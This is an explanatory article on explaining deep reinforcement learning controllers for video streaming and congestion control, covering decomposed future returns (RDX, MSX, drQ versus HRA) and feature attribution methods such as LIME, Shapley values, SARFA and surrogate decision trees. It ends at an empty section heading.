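# Explaining deep reinforcement learning controllers by their expected future rewards or by their input features

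## What does a reinforcement learning controller do, and what do its operators want explained?

Explainable reinforcement learning studies how to make a trained controller's decisions understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward that grades the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can tell from its parameters why it chose them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the problem and finds no agreed way of classifying them. Two broad approaches matter for controllers of computer systems. One scores the inputs that influenced a decision. The other estimates the future rewards that each possible decision would bring, split into parts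 such as picture quality and interruptions.

### A controller for streaming video

Most online video reaches the viewer in chunks a few seconds long. The provider encodes each chunk in advance at several bitrates, where a higher bitrate means a sharper picture and a larger file. The player downloads the chunks one by one into a buffer, which holds video the viewer has not yet seen. In adaptive bitrate streaming, an algorithm picks the bitrate before each download. If it picks a bitrate too high for the connection, the buffer empties and the video stalls. If it picks one too low, the picture is blurrier than the connection requires.

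In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a neural network to make this choice. Their controller, Pensieve, illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is what the controller observes when it chooses: the throughput and download times of the last eight chunks, the buffer level, the last bitrate, the number of chunks left, and the size of the next chunk at each available bitrate. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) counts 25 input numbers. The *action* is the bitrate of the next chunk, one of six between 300 and 4300 kilobits per second (kbps). The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. In Pensieve, it is a network that outputs a probability for each of the six bitrates. "Controller" and "policy" both refer to this trained network.

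After each chunk comes a *reward*, which in the simplest version of Pensieve is

reward = quality − 4.3 × seconds of stalling − change in quality

Quality here is the bitrate in megabits per second (Mbps), and any change in it, up or down, reduces the controller's reward. One second of frozen picture reduces the reward by as much as a chunk at the highest bitrate adds.

The effects of a choice outlast the chunk. A high bitrate drains the buffer, and the stall may come only several chunks later. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

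G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With Pensieve's value of 0.99, a reward 100 chunks ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The *Q-value*, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. It is an expectation because the same action can turn out well or badly, depending on later network conditions.

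A trained Pensieve does not output Q-values, so anyone who wants to know the expected return of a particular bitrate has to estimate it by other means. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each state to help improve the network that chooses bitrates. The critic does not have to run after training, and its output would not be enough anyway because it gives one total per state rather than a separate figure for each bitrate.

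Congestion control, which regulates how fast a computer sends data into a shared network, is the other standard example, and here the actions are continuous. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained a controller called Aurora, which outputs a real number at the start of each short interval to scale the sending rate up or down. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent. The reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a share of the packets sent. According to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), Aurora reached 93 per cent utilisation on a link of varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points above CUBIC, a widely used hand-written scheme. Future rewards matter here too. With γ set to 0, so that only the immediate reward counted, Jay and colleagues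 got no useful policy. With 0.5 they eventually got a reasonable one, and 0.99 gave the best results quickly.

### Environments driven from outside

In both examples the controller governs only part of what happens next. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, distinguish quantities that respond to the controller's actions, such as the buffer level, from exogenous ones, such as bandwidth, which change regardless. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, gave such systems a formal definition, the input-driven Markov decision process. A slightly simplified form, which Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, use, is the tuple (S, A, Z, P_s, P_z, r, γ):

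- S and A are the sets of states and actions, and r and γ are the reward function and the discount factor.
- Z is the set of input traces, recorded sequences of outside conditions such as bandwidth. A single value in a trace is z.
- P_s(s' | s, a, z') is the probability of the next state s', given the present state, the action and the next input value z'.
- P_z(z' | z) is the probability of the next input value, given the present one.

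The probability of arriving at s' and z' together is P_s(s' | s, a, z') · P_z(z' | z). The action appears only in the first factor because the controller cannot influence the bandwidth. In the more general 2018 original, the next input may depend on the whole history of inputs, and the reward depends explicitly on the input as well as on the state and action.

Suppose that the buffer holds 5 seconds of video, the last chunk came at 1850 kbps, and Pensieve can either stay at that bitrate or step up to 2850 kbps. A four-second chunk at the higher bitrate contains 11.4 megabits, which take 3 seconds to arrive at a bandwidth of 3.8 Mbps. At 1.9 Mbps the chunk takes 6 seconds, so the buffer runs out and the picture freezes for the last second.

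| Action | Bandwidth | Download time | Stalling | Reward for this chunk | Return over two chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step up to 2850 kbps | 3.8 Mbps | 3.0 s | none | 1.85 | 4.67 |
| Step up to 2850 kbps | 1.9 Mbps | 6.0 s | 1.0 s | −2.45 | −8.14 |
| Stay at 1850 kbps | 3.8 Mbps | 1.9 s | none | 1.85 | 3.68 |
| Stay at 1850 kbps | 1.9 Mbps | 3.9 s | none | 1.85 | 3.68 |

The last column assumes that the bandwidth holds and that the controller repeats its bitrate for one more chunk. The first two rows have the same state and action, but their rewards differ by 4.3. On the fast trace, the two actions earn the same reward for the first chunk, because the penalty for changing quality cancels the gain in quality. Stepping up earns more only from the second chunk on. Over these two chunks, stepping up has the higher expected return only if the probability of the fast trace is above roughly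 92 per cent. The Q-value therefore depends on P_z, and the state contains only limited evidence about P_z, in the form of past throughput.

Luck of this sort also interferes with learning. In a 2018 paper, Mao and colleagues describe a controller that sends incoming jobs to one of two servers, where the best rule is to join the shorter queue. A standard algorithm had difficulty learning even this rule, because a burst of large jobs after a right choice produces a poor return and a quiet spell after a wrong one produces a good return. The researchers then compared each return with the return expected under the same sequence of arrivals. This reduced the variance of the training signal fiftyfold and raised the reward in testing by 33 per cent. Anyone estimating Q-values to explain a decision faces the same noise.

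A full simulator would need P_z, which for streaming is a model of how internet bandwidth changes over time. Patel and colleagues call building such a model an open problem. Engineers instead replay recorded traces, with the simulator looking up the next recorded value at every step. For Pensieve, Mao and colleagues prepared 2000 traces of 320 seconds each and trained on 80 per cent of them. Half came from American broadband measurements and half from mobile devices on buses, trains and other transport in Norway. Their simulator simulates 100 hours of video in ten minutes.

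Replaying a trace recorded under one series of bitrates to test another assumes that bandwidth does not depend on the controller's actions, which is only approximately true. On a test link of 6 Mbps, Pensieve's designers found that low-bitrate chunks achieved less throughput because the transport protocol restarts slowly after each pause. The simulator's assumption held only when they switched that behaviour off. The assumption is even less reliable in congestion control, where other senders on the link may react to the controller's actions. Replay is also unavailable on live traffic, because the rest of the trace has not yet been recorded.

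The rewards, by contrast, are unusually convenient. They are dense, meaning that every step brings an informative number, whereas in chess or a maze the reward may come only at the end. They are also usually a weighted sum of named performance measures, because operators want several things at once. Designers choose both the weights and the form of the reward. The Pensieve paper, for example, uses three versions, which measure quality on different scales and weight stalling by 4.3, 2.66 and 8. Some input-driven systems have a reward that can't be split, as in the two-server example, where the only term is for delay.

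### Three questions about one decision

Operators hesitate to let such controllers run live networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile networks, notes that the controllers' opacity makes it harder to attribute faults, troubleshoot and hold anyone accountable after deployment. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) add that these controllers choose actions partly at random, which further limits trust and auditing.

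Operators want to know, among other things, how a controller behaves overall. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) searches for conditions in which a learned controller fails although good performance is possible. Under such conditions, three controllers, including Pensieve, performed 43 to 64 per cent worse than the best of several hand-written rules. That gap shows that something is wrong, but to find out what, an operator has to look at single decisions, about which three different questions are easily confused. Suppose that the controller in the example stayed at 1850 kbps.

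"Why 1850 rather than 2850?" is a contrastive question, of the form "why action A rather than action B?" In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) call A the fact and B the foil. A good answer names a difference between the two that matters to the choice; listing things that matter equally to both is not enough. Patel and colleagues add a version that compares states, asking why the controller picked medium quality at one moment and high quality a moment later, when the recent history looked much the same.

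*What would have followed from 2850?* The operator wants a forecast. This may be the average return over all the bandwidths that could have come, which is the Q-value, or the outcome on the one trace that did come, which an engineer can replay afterwards. The two can favour different actions. Even if the fast trace had a probability of 90 per cent, staying at 1850 had the higher average return, although stepping up would have turned out better most of the time. A forecast also doesn't fully explain why the controller chose 1850 rather than 2850. Training pushes a policy towards actions with high returns, but a network like Pensieve's doesn't compute returns when it chooses. If it stays at 1850 where 2850 would have been better on average, a correct forecast shows that the choice was a mistake but not why the network made it.

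An operator might ask what input would have made the controller choose 2850. One answer might be that it would have stepped up with 12 seconds in the buffer instead of 5. That can be true of the controller even where stepping up would be a mistake, because the answer leaves out the consequences. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trace this kind of question to work on classifiers, where the standard example is a rejected loan applicant who asks what to change in the application. In reinforcement learning, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied the idea only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. It is harder to apply in computer networks because the altered input has to be a state that could occur. Throughput is chunk size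 divided by download time, so none of the three can change alone. Hè and colleagues make the same objection to stress tests that alter a congestion controller's inputs freely, since these can produce a fully used link with massive packet loss and no congestion.

The literature uses "counterfactual" for both of the last two questions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes earlier work on altered states from its own search for alternative actions with better outcomes. Below, the *factual action* is the one the controller takes, and a *counterfactual action* is one it could have taken but did not.

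Both approaches are usually *post-hoc*, which means they explain a controller after training without changing it. *Feature attribution* scores each input by how much it influenced the controller's output. LIME is a common method, and scores laid over an image form a saliency map. *Decomposed future returns* are the parts of the Q-value for one state and action that come from each kind of reward c, so that Q^π(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a). CrystalBox, the method of Patel and colleagues, predicts them for a controller that is already trained. In the streaming example, with the fast trace at 90 per cent and only two chunks counted, stepping up gets 5.67 for quality, −1.00 for the change and −1.28 for stalling, a total of 3.39. Staying gets 3.68 for quality and 0 for the other two. Staying therefore scores higher, but without the risk of a stall, stepping up would have won by about one point.

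## How does splitting the expected return explain a choice between two actions?

The streaming example had only two chunks and two possible bandwidths, so the return components could be worked out by hand. A controller for real streams has to learn them from experience, and some learning rules produce components that misrepresent what the controller will do.

### From a sum of rewards to a sum of returns

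The split starts from a reward that, like Pensieve's, is itself a sum of named parts, r = Σ_c r_c. Each part includes its weight and sign. Substituting the sum into the definition of the Q-value gives:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ Σ_i γ^i r_{t+i} ]

= E[ Σ_i γ^i Σ_c r_{c,t+i} ]

= Σ_c E[ Σ_i γ^i r_{c,t+i} ]

= Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a)

Each expectation averages over the futures that begin with action a in state s and then follow the policy π. The third line only changes the order of addition. This works even though quality and stalling depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the derivation for a controller that acts at random, and the same steps hold for any fixed policy. The parts must share one discount factor, as *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement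 Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) notes.

### Reward differences and minimal sufficient explanations

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used this identity to answer contrastive questions. Their *reward difference explanation* (RDX) subtracts the components of the rejected action a₂ from those of the chosen action a₁:

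Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive Δ_c is a reason for the chosen action, and a negative one is a reason against it. The Δ_c values add up to the gap between the two actions' Q-values. An operator can read them from a bar chart with one bar per component.

Three bars are easy to read, but some rewards have many more parts. The reward for OpenAI's controller for the video game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten measures, such as kills, deaths and net worth. For such cases the researchers defined the *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which keeps only the reasons that settle the comparison. The calculation has four steps:

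1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. The result is the disadvantage of a₁: d = Σ |Δ_c| over all c with Δ_c < 0.
2. Find the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than d. This set is MSX+. To find it, take the positive differences from the largest down until their sum exceeds d.
3. Add up the differences in MSX+ again, but leave out the smallest. The result is the just-insufficient advantage: v = Σ_{c∈MSX+} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX+} Δ_c.
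4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than v. This set is MSX−, and it shows why a₁ needs every reason in MSX+.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A controller has chosen medium quality, and an operator asks why it did not choose high quality.

| | Quality | Change in quality | Stalling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium quality | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
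| High quality | 3.8 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 1.9 |
| Difference (medium − high) | −0.8 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |

Only the quality component favours high quality, so d = 0.8. The stalling difference of 1.3 exceeds d on its own, so MSX+ = {stalling}. Removing stalling from that set gives v = 0, which the quality difference exceeds, so MSX− = {quality}. The operator learns that, by the controller's estimates, high quality would bring a sharper picture over the coming chunks but also enough extra stalling to outweigh it. With Pensieve's weight of 4.3 per second, the stalling difference corresponds to about 0.3 seconds of expected stalling, after discounting. Fewer changes in quality also favour medium, but the controller would choose medium without them.

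The third and fourth steps matter more when one reason is not enough. Suppose that high quality had a quality component of 4.4 instead of 3.8. Then d rises to 1.4, and stalling alone no longer outweighs it. MSX+ must also include the change in quality, which brings the sum to 1.6. Leaving out that weaker reason gives a v of 1.3, which is less than the quality difference of 1.4. Medium quality still wins, but by only 0.2, and it needs both reasons to do so.

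If the chosen action has a higher expected return on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, because there is no trade-off to explain. The comparison may also depend on every component, in which case the MSX is as long as the RDX.

The explanation also depends on how the designer divided the reward, and van Seijen and colleagues point out that any reward can be divided in infinitely many ways. If quality and the change in quality were combined into a single picture component, the differences in the table would be −0.5 for the picture and +1.3 for stalling. The controller would make the same choice, but the operator would no longer see that high quality also brings more switching.

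Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) introduced minimal sufficient explanations in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* to explain the recommendations of planners that have a complete model of their environment. Each term is the expected number of times a situation will occur, multiplied by the reward it brings. An explanation is sufficient if its terms prove the recommended action better than every alternative, even if every omitted term takes its worst possible value. They tested the method on a planner that recommends university courses, based on the records of 14,000 students. Of 182 explanations, 134 needed one term and the rest needed two, out of a possible four. For a second planner, which helps people with dementia wash their hands, explanations needed between two and six of 19 terms.

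The later version is less strict. It uses the controller's own estimates of the disadvantages instead of the worst case, which makes explanations shorter. It also compares only two actions at a time, so an operator who wants to know why Pensieve chose one of its six bitrates over all the others would need five comparisons.

### Why all components must describe the same policy

Each component predicts one kind of reward, and the components add up to an expected return only if they are all computed for the same policy. For example, a video player could avoid most stalling by always picking the lowest bitrate, or get the sharpest picture by always picking the highest. Adding the stalling component of the first policy to the quality component of the second gives a return that no controller can achieve.

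Learning rules can make this mistake. Q-learning, a standard way to learn Q-values, keeps an estimate for each state and action and corrects it after every step. For a decomposed reward, suppose that action a in state s has just brought the reward r_c and led to the state s'. The correction is then

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s', a') ]

where the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. To look ahead, the rule has to assume some next action a'. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three choices:

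- **HRA**, the hybrid reward architecture of van Seijen's group, lets each component assume its own best action, a' = argmax_a Q_c(s', a). Different components can therefore assume different actions.
- **drSARSA** assumes the action that the controller really takes next. During training this is sometimes a random one, because the controller has to explore.
- **drQ**, or decomposed reward Q-learning, assumes the action with the highest total, a' = argmax_a Σ_c Q_c(s', a), for all components.

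Suppose that the invented table holds the current estimates for s', and that the controller picks at random between the two qualities 10 per cent of the time. The three rules then look ahead to the following values (for drSARSA, on average):

| Rule | Quality | Change in quality | Stalling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 3.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| drSARSA | 3.04 | −0.215 | −0.165 | 2.66 |
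| drQ | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 2.7 |

HRA combines the sharp picture of high quality with the rare stalls of medium quality and arrives at 3.5, although neither action is worth more than 2.7. Laroche and colleagues trace this error to taking the best value of each component before adding them up. The resulting sum is never less than the best total, and it is greater whenever the components favour different actions.

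In the simplest example, the controller can either collect one of two rewards, which ends the episode, or wait. Each component's estimate for waiting is nearly the full amount of its own reward, because it is calculated as if the controller will collect that reward next. With two equal rewards and a discount factor above 0.5, waiting has the highest total estimate, so the controller waits forever. In a maze game with fruit and ghosts, a controller trained this way with a discount factor of 0.9 went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close.

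The drSARSA rule goes back to *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003). Russell and Zimdars built a controller from several learners, each with its own reward, and a central arbitrator that picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values. They found that the controller behaves optimally if each learner uses SARSA, which learns from the actions actually taken, but suboptimally if each uses Q-learning on its own. The components in drSARSA add up correctly, but explanations based on them describe the controller as it behaved in training, including its random actions. In the table, the stalling component is −0.165 instead of −0.1 because the controller picks high quality one time in twenty. Engineers typically switch exploration off after training, and an explanation would then include stalls that the controller no longer causes. According to Juozapaitis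 and colleagues, exploring less during training would not solve the problem, because a contrastive explanation also needs accurate values for actions that the controller normally avoids.

The drQ rule avoids both errors. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from a 2004 algorithm for teams of cooperating agents. Laroche and colleagues had used the same rule, which they called "empathic planning", and shown that it leads to the best overall policy if every component's learner receives the full state. For an explanation, each component's estimate must also be correct. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, in systems with finitely many states and actions, each estimate Q_c(s, a) converges with probability 1 to Q_c^π*(s, a), its true value under the optimal policy π*. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that training updates every action in every state infinitely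 often and that the learning rates satisfy Σα_t = ∞ and Σα_t² < ∞.

The standard proof that Q-learning converges relies on every update being a contraction, an operation that brings any two sets of estimates closer together. This argument doesn't directly apply to a single component, because the next action also depends on the estimates for all the other components. The researchers showed that drQ behaves like a contraction after a finite number of updates and then converges to the correct component values.

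The theorem applies to tables with one entry per state and action. Streaming needs a neural network because buffer levels and download times vary continuously. For such cases, the researchers propose drDQN, which learns one network output per component and action and chooses the next action by the same rule, but they give no proof for this method.

### Phantom gold in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural versions of the three rules in Cliffworld, a grid small enough that the true components can be calculated exactly. Some cells contain cliffs, which subtract 10 points, or gold bars, which add 10. The grid also has a monster to avoid and two treasures, worth 1 and 15 points. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best route leads around and along the cliffs to the larger treasure.

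At intervals during training, the researchers compared each controller's learned components with the true ones for its current policy. The average error fell almost to zero for drQ and drSARSA, and both controllers learned the best route. HRA's components remained far from the true values, and its controller did not find that route.

In the cell directly below the treasure, the correct move is up, but the HRA controller moved right into the wall and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out. The components show why: its treasure component was similar for all four moves, because a controller that bumps into the wall can still step up afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing one step lowers the treasure's value only from 15 to 14.85. Its gold component, however, was higher for the three moves that do not end the episode, because a controller that pursued only gold could still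 collect some after any of them. The sum for moving right therefore included both gold and treasure, which made it higher than the sum for moving up, even though the controller collected neither.

These components correctly explain the HRA controller's decision, since it chooses by adding them up. It moves right because of the phantom gold. But the components are wrong as a forecast of what the controller will collect, and an operator who saw only the bar chart could easily conclude that the controller was on its way to the gold.

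Van Seijen and colleagues designed HRA to speed up learning, not to explain decisions. They describe its target as "generally not consistent", meaning that it need not lead to the best policy. Each component typically depends on only a few inputs, which makes it easier to learn, and the method scored above human level in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In a fruit-collecting task, HRA did best when each component estimated the returns of a policy that acts at random. Such components add up exactly to the expected return of the random policy, which nobody would deploy as a controller. Checking that the parts sum to the total is therefore not enough to validate an explanation.

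### What the method requires

Splitting the expected return requires a reward that is a sum of parts the operator can understand. Pensieve's reward meets both conditions. A reward such as throughput divided by delay does not, and turning it into a sum would change what the controller learns to do. According to *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), most rewards in robotics only record whether the task succeeded, which leaves nothing to split. The researchers therefore designed new rewards based on properties of objects. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up objects of a certain shape in a certain order of colours. It preferred a blue cube to a red one because the blue cube's expected return was 0.54 higher for colour and only 0.23 lower for shape. The system showed such differences in bar charts and template sentences,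 and passed them to a language model that answered follow-up questions.

The method also requires a controller that learns Q-values and chooses among a limited number of actions. Pensieve outputs probabilities and Aurora outputs a real number, so engineers would have to replace the training algorithm of either one before using drQ. They would also need access to training, and the simulator would have to output each part of the reward separately. An operator who receives a finished controller lacks this access and would need a different method to learn the components of the expected return after training.

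In an input-driven environment, the components are averages over the traces used in training. If those traces come mostly from home broadband, the stalling component may underestimate stalling for a viewer on a train. The drQ theorem does not rule out this error, because it guarantees correct values only for the environment in which the controller learned.

### Later extensions

Reward decomposition has nevertheless become the main way to explain single actions by their rewards. Saulières's survey lists ten works that do this, and eight of them use reward decomposition. A closely related method, which the survey describes separately, splits the Q-value by the type of state the controller will reach instead of by the type of reward.

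*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, by Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024), describes the application closest to streaming. In their simulations, several cooperating controllers adjust the video encoding for virtual and augmented reality over a wireless network. The team's Q-value is split by controller and by kind of reward. The original reward combined delay, data rate and the share of packets delivered, and splitting it showed that packet delivery contributed most to good performance. The researchers then used the components during training to improve the controllers' choice of actions. Their best version reduced delay by up to 33.3 per cent and packet loss by up to 67.9 per cent compared with a simpler scheme that adjusts packet sizes. According to *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, by Xiao, Hu and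 colleagues (2026), most efforts to explain AI in wireless systems still apply methods designed for vision or language tasks.

Other work makes the components easier to obtain or more detailed. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model identifies the parts of the reward function from its code and rewrites the code to return them separately. This saves engineers some work but leaves the choice of meaningful parts to the language model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component by time step, which again requires the total reward to be a linear combination of its parts.

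*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the components to change behaviour by multiplying each one by an adjustable weight before adding them up. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary reward decomposition, and a negative weight turns a reward into a punishment. Operators can change the weights even after training. In the invented example, reducing the weight on stalling from 1 to below about 0.38 would make the controller choose high quality. The operator could still see from the components why the controller now prefers high quality, but couldn't rely on them to forecast future rewards until the controller had been retrained. Until then, they would describe the controller under its old weights, which chose medium quality in situations like this one.

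## What can feature attribution answer, and what can it not?

Feature attribution works on almost any trained controller, whereas drQ provides return components only for controllers trained with its rule. Attribution scores refer to one output, such as the probability that Pensieve gives to 1850 kbps. Many methods compute these scores, and a score of 0.3 for the buffer level means something different in each.

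### From gradients to Shapley values

The simplest score is the gradient ∂f/∂s_i, which measures how fast an output f would change if the input s_i alone changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all inputs, but it requires access to the network's parameters. A gradient also describes only very small changes. If Pensieve gives 1850 kbps a probability of 99.9 per cent, the gradients of that probability will usually be close to zero, even if a nearly empty buffer would make it choose a lower bitrate. Researchers therefore often use the gradients of the network's raw action scores, before it converts them into probabilities.

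Perturbation methods make larger changes and measure how the output responds. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied the idea to controllers that play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They blur one small patch at a time:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here, I is the original screen and A is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is close to 1 at pixel (i, j) and fades to 0 around it, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The patch's score is half the squared change in the policy's output, ½‖π(I) − π(Φ)‖². A second map applies the same calculation to the critic. To save time, the researchers blur patches around only every fifth pixel and interpolate the remaining scores.

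Other perturbation methods differ in what they remove. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, a 2021 comparison, includes a method that blacks out patches of the screen and another, RISE, that applies many random masks. A streaming controller has no screen, but an engineer can replace its buffer reading with a typical value and do the same calculation.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced for classifiers in 2016, changes many inputs at once. It has four steps:

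1. Make many altered copies of the state.
2. Run the controller on each copy and record the output, for example the probability of 1850 kbps.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original state.
4. Fit a linear formula, f ≈ β₀ + Σ β_i s_i, to the weighted results, usually keeping only a few inputs.

The coefficients β_i are the scores. They are reliable only where a straight line fits the controller's behaviour near the state. The copies can also be states that could never occur, such as one whose download time does not match its chunk size and throughput.

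Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a controller, the inputs are the players. The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much the output changes when each one appears. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

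F is the set of all n inputs, and v(C) is the expected output when only the inputs in C are known. Suppose that a controller has two inputs and that its probability of choosing 2850 kbps in some state is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Known inputs | Probability of 2850 kbps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Buffer level | 0.15 |
| Throughput | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.10 |

Revealing the buffer level lowers the probability by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.325. For throughput, the changes are +0.10 and −0.05, so its Shapley value is +0.025. The two values add up to −0.30, the total change in probability from revealing both features. In 1953, Shapley proved that no other division meets four conditions of fairness. The shares must add up to the total, players with equal effects must get equal shares, players with no effect must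 get nothing, and a player's share in a sum of games must equal the sum of its shares in the individual games.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because it involves every subset of the inputs, and Pensieve's 25 inputs have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, subsets. SHAP, a popular Python package, therefore approximates the values, for example by sampling subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the output when some inputs are missing and another to predict the Shapley values themselves. Once trained, the networks can be reused to explain many states.

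Every version also needs a definition of "unknown". SHAP fills in missing inputs with values drawn independently of the known ones, which again creates impossible states. Averaging instead over only the real states that match the known inputs avoids this, but it can give credit to an input that the network doesn't use. If a controller used only throughput, download time would still receive a score because the two are correlated.

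### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Choosing which output to explain matters as much as choosing a method. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier researchers had applied SHAP to policies and critics without working out what the scores meant. Their own framework, SVERL, separates three targets, which they named in an extended version, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025):

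- *Behaviour* is the probability of an action. The scores say which inputs led the controller to act as it did.
- A *prediction* is an estimate of the expected return, such as the critic's. The scores say which inputs raised or lowered the estimate.
- An *outcome* is the expected return itself. To score it, the method hides inputs from the controller in the state under study, lets it see everything in all other states, and calculates how much return it loses.

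A feature's scores for behaviour, outcome and prediction can differ. Suppose a self-driving car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, although the route to the left is equally short. The sign gets credit for the behaviour but not for the outcome, since the car would do as well without it. In another example, a program plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, and every game ends in a draw. Every square scores zero for the prediction, because the predicted return is zero whatever the board looks like. The opponent's two marks still score highly for the outcome, because the program might fail to block a winning line if it couldn't see them.

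Outcome scores can be negative. For example, when a simulated taxi has not yet picked up its passenger, seeing the destination reduces the controller's expected return. If the controller sees the destination but not where the passenger is waiting, it becomes more likely to drive to the destination first.

Outcome scores take the future into account, but they require the expected return of an altered policy, which in streaming depends on future bandwidth. They also divide up only the total return, so an operator might learn that the buffer reading added two points but not whether those points came from sharper pictures or fewer stalls. The examples are also small. The largest is a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states, which Beechey and colleagues describe as the feasible limit of exact calculation.

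### Scores for a particular action

Perturbation methods often highlight inputs that matter in general but have little to do with the chosen action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, show this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap. Removing it makes all of White's moves much worse, however, so earlier methods mark it as important. The researchers' method, SARFA, scores an input in four steps:

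1. Remove the input, which turns the state s into s'. Convert the Q-values in both states into relative preferences, P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).
2. Calculate how far the preference for the chosen action â falls: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s', â).
3. Leave out â and measure how much the preferences among the remaining actions shift. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if nothing shifts. Convert it into K = 1 / (1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the shift grows.
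4. Combine the two: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp). This harmonic mean is low if either K or Δp is low.

If removing an input lowers every Q-value by 5, a method that uses the raw change in Q(s, â) gives the input a score of 5. SARFA gives it a score of 0 because the action preferences it compares depend only on the differences between Q-values, which stay the same here.

To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three chess experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched their choices better than two earlier methods did, and its maps helped players solve puzzles. Agreement with experts shows that a map looks sensible to people who understand the game, but not that Stockfish relied on the same pieces.

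SARFA compares the chosen action with all the others together, so it does not specifically compare a choice of 1850 kbps with 2850 kbps. It also needs Q-values, which Pensieve does not output. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) takes the contrast further by training a network to produce separate maps for the chosen action and for the alternatives, which may be almost as probable.

### Decision trees that imitate the controller

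Surrogate decision trees describe the whole controller instead of scoring inputs for one decision. Metis (2020) and Trustee (2022) build such trees for networking systems. They run the controller, record its action in each state, and fit a tree to the records. Each branching point in the tree is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the buffer holds more than ten seconds of video. The tools then prune the less important branches. An operator can explain a decision by following the path from the top of the tree to the action at the end.

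A short path through a decision tree is easier to use than a list of scores because it contains thresholds. But controllers for real systems need large trees. One Trustee tree for a streaming controller had 195 decision nodes before pruning and 61 after. Agua, a later method, explains decisions by higher-level concepts instead.

A tree can also output a different action from the controller it imitates, which *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) calls a fidelity gap. The path through the tree then explains a decision that the controller did not make.

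### Two similar states, two different bitrates

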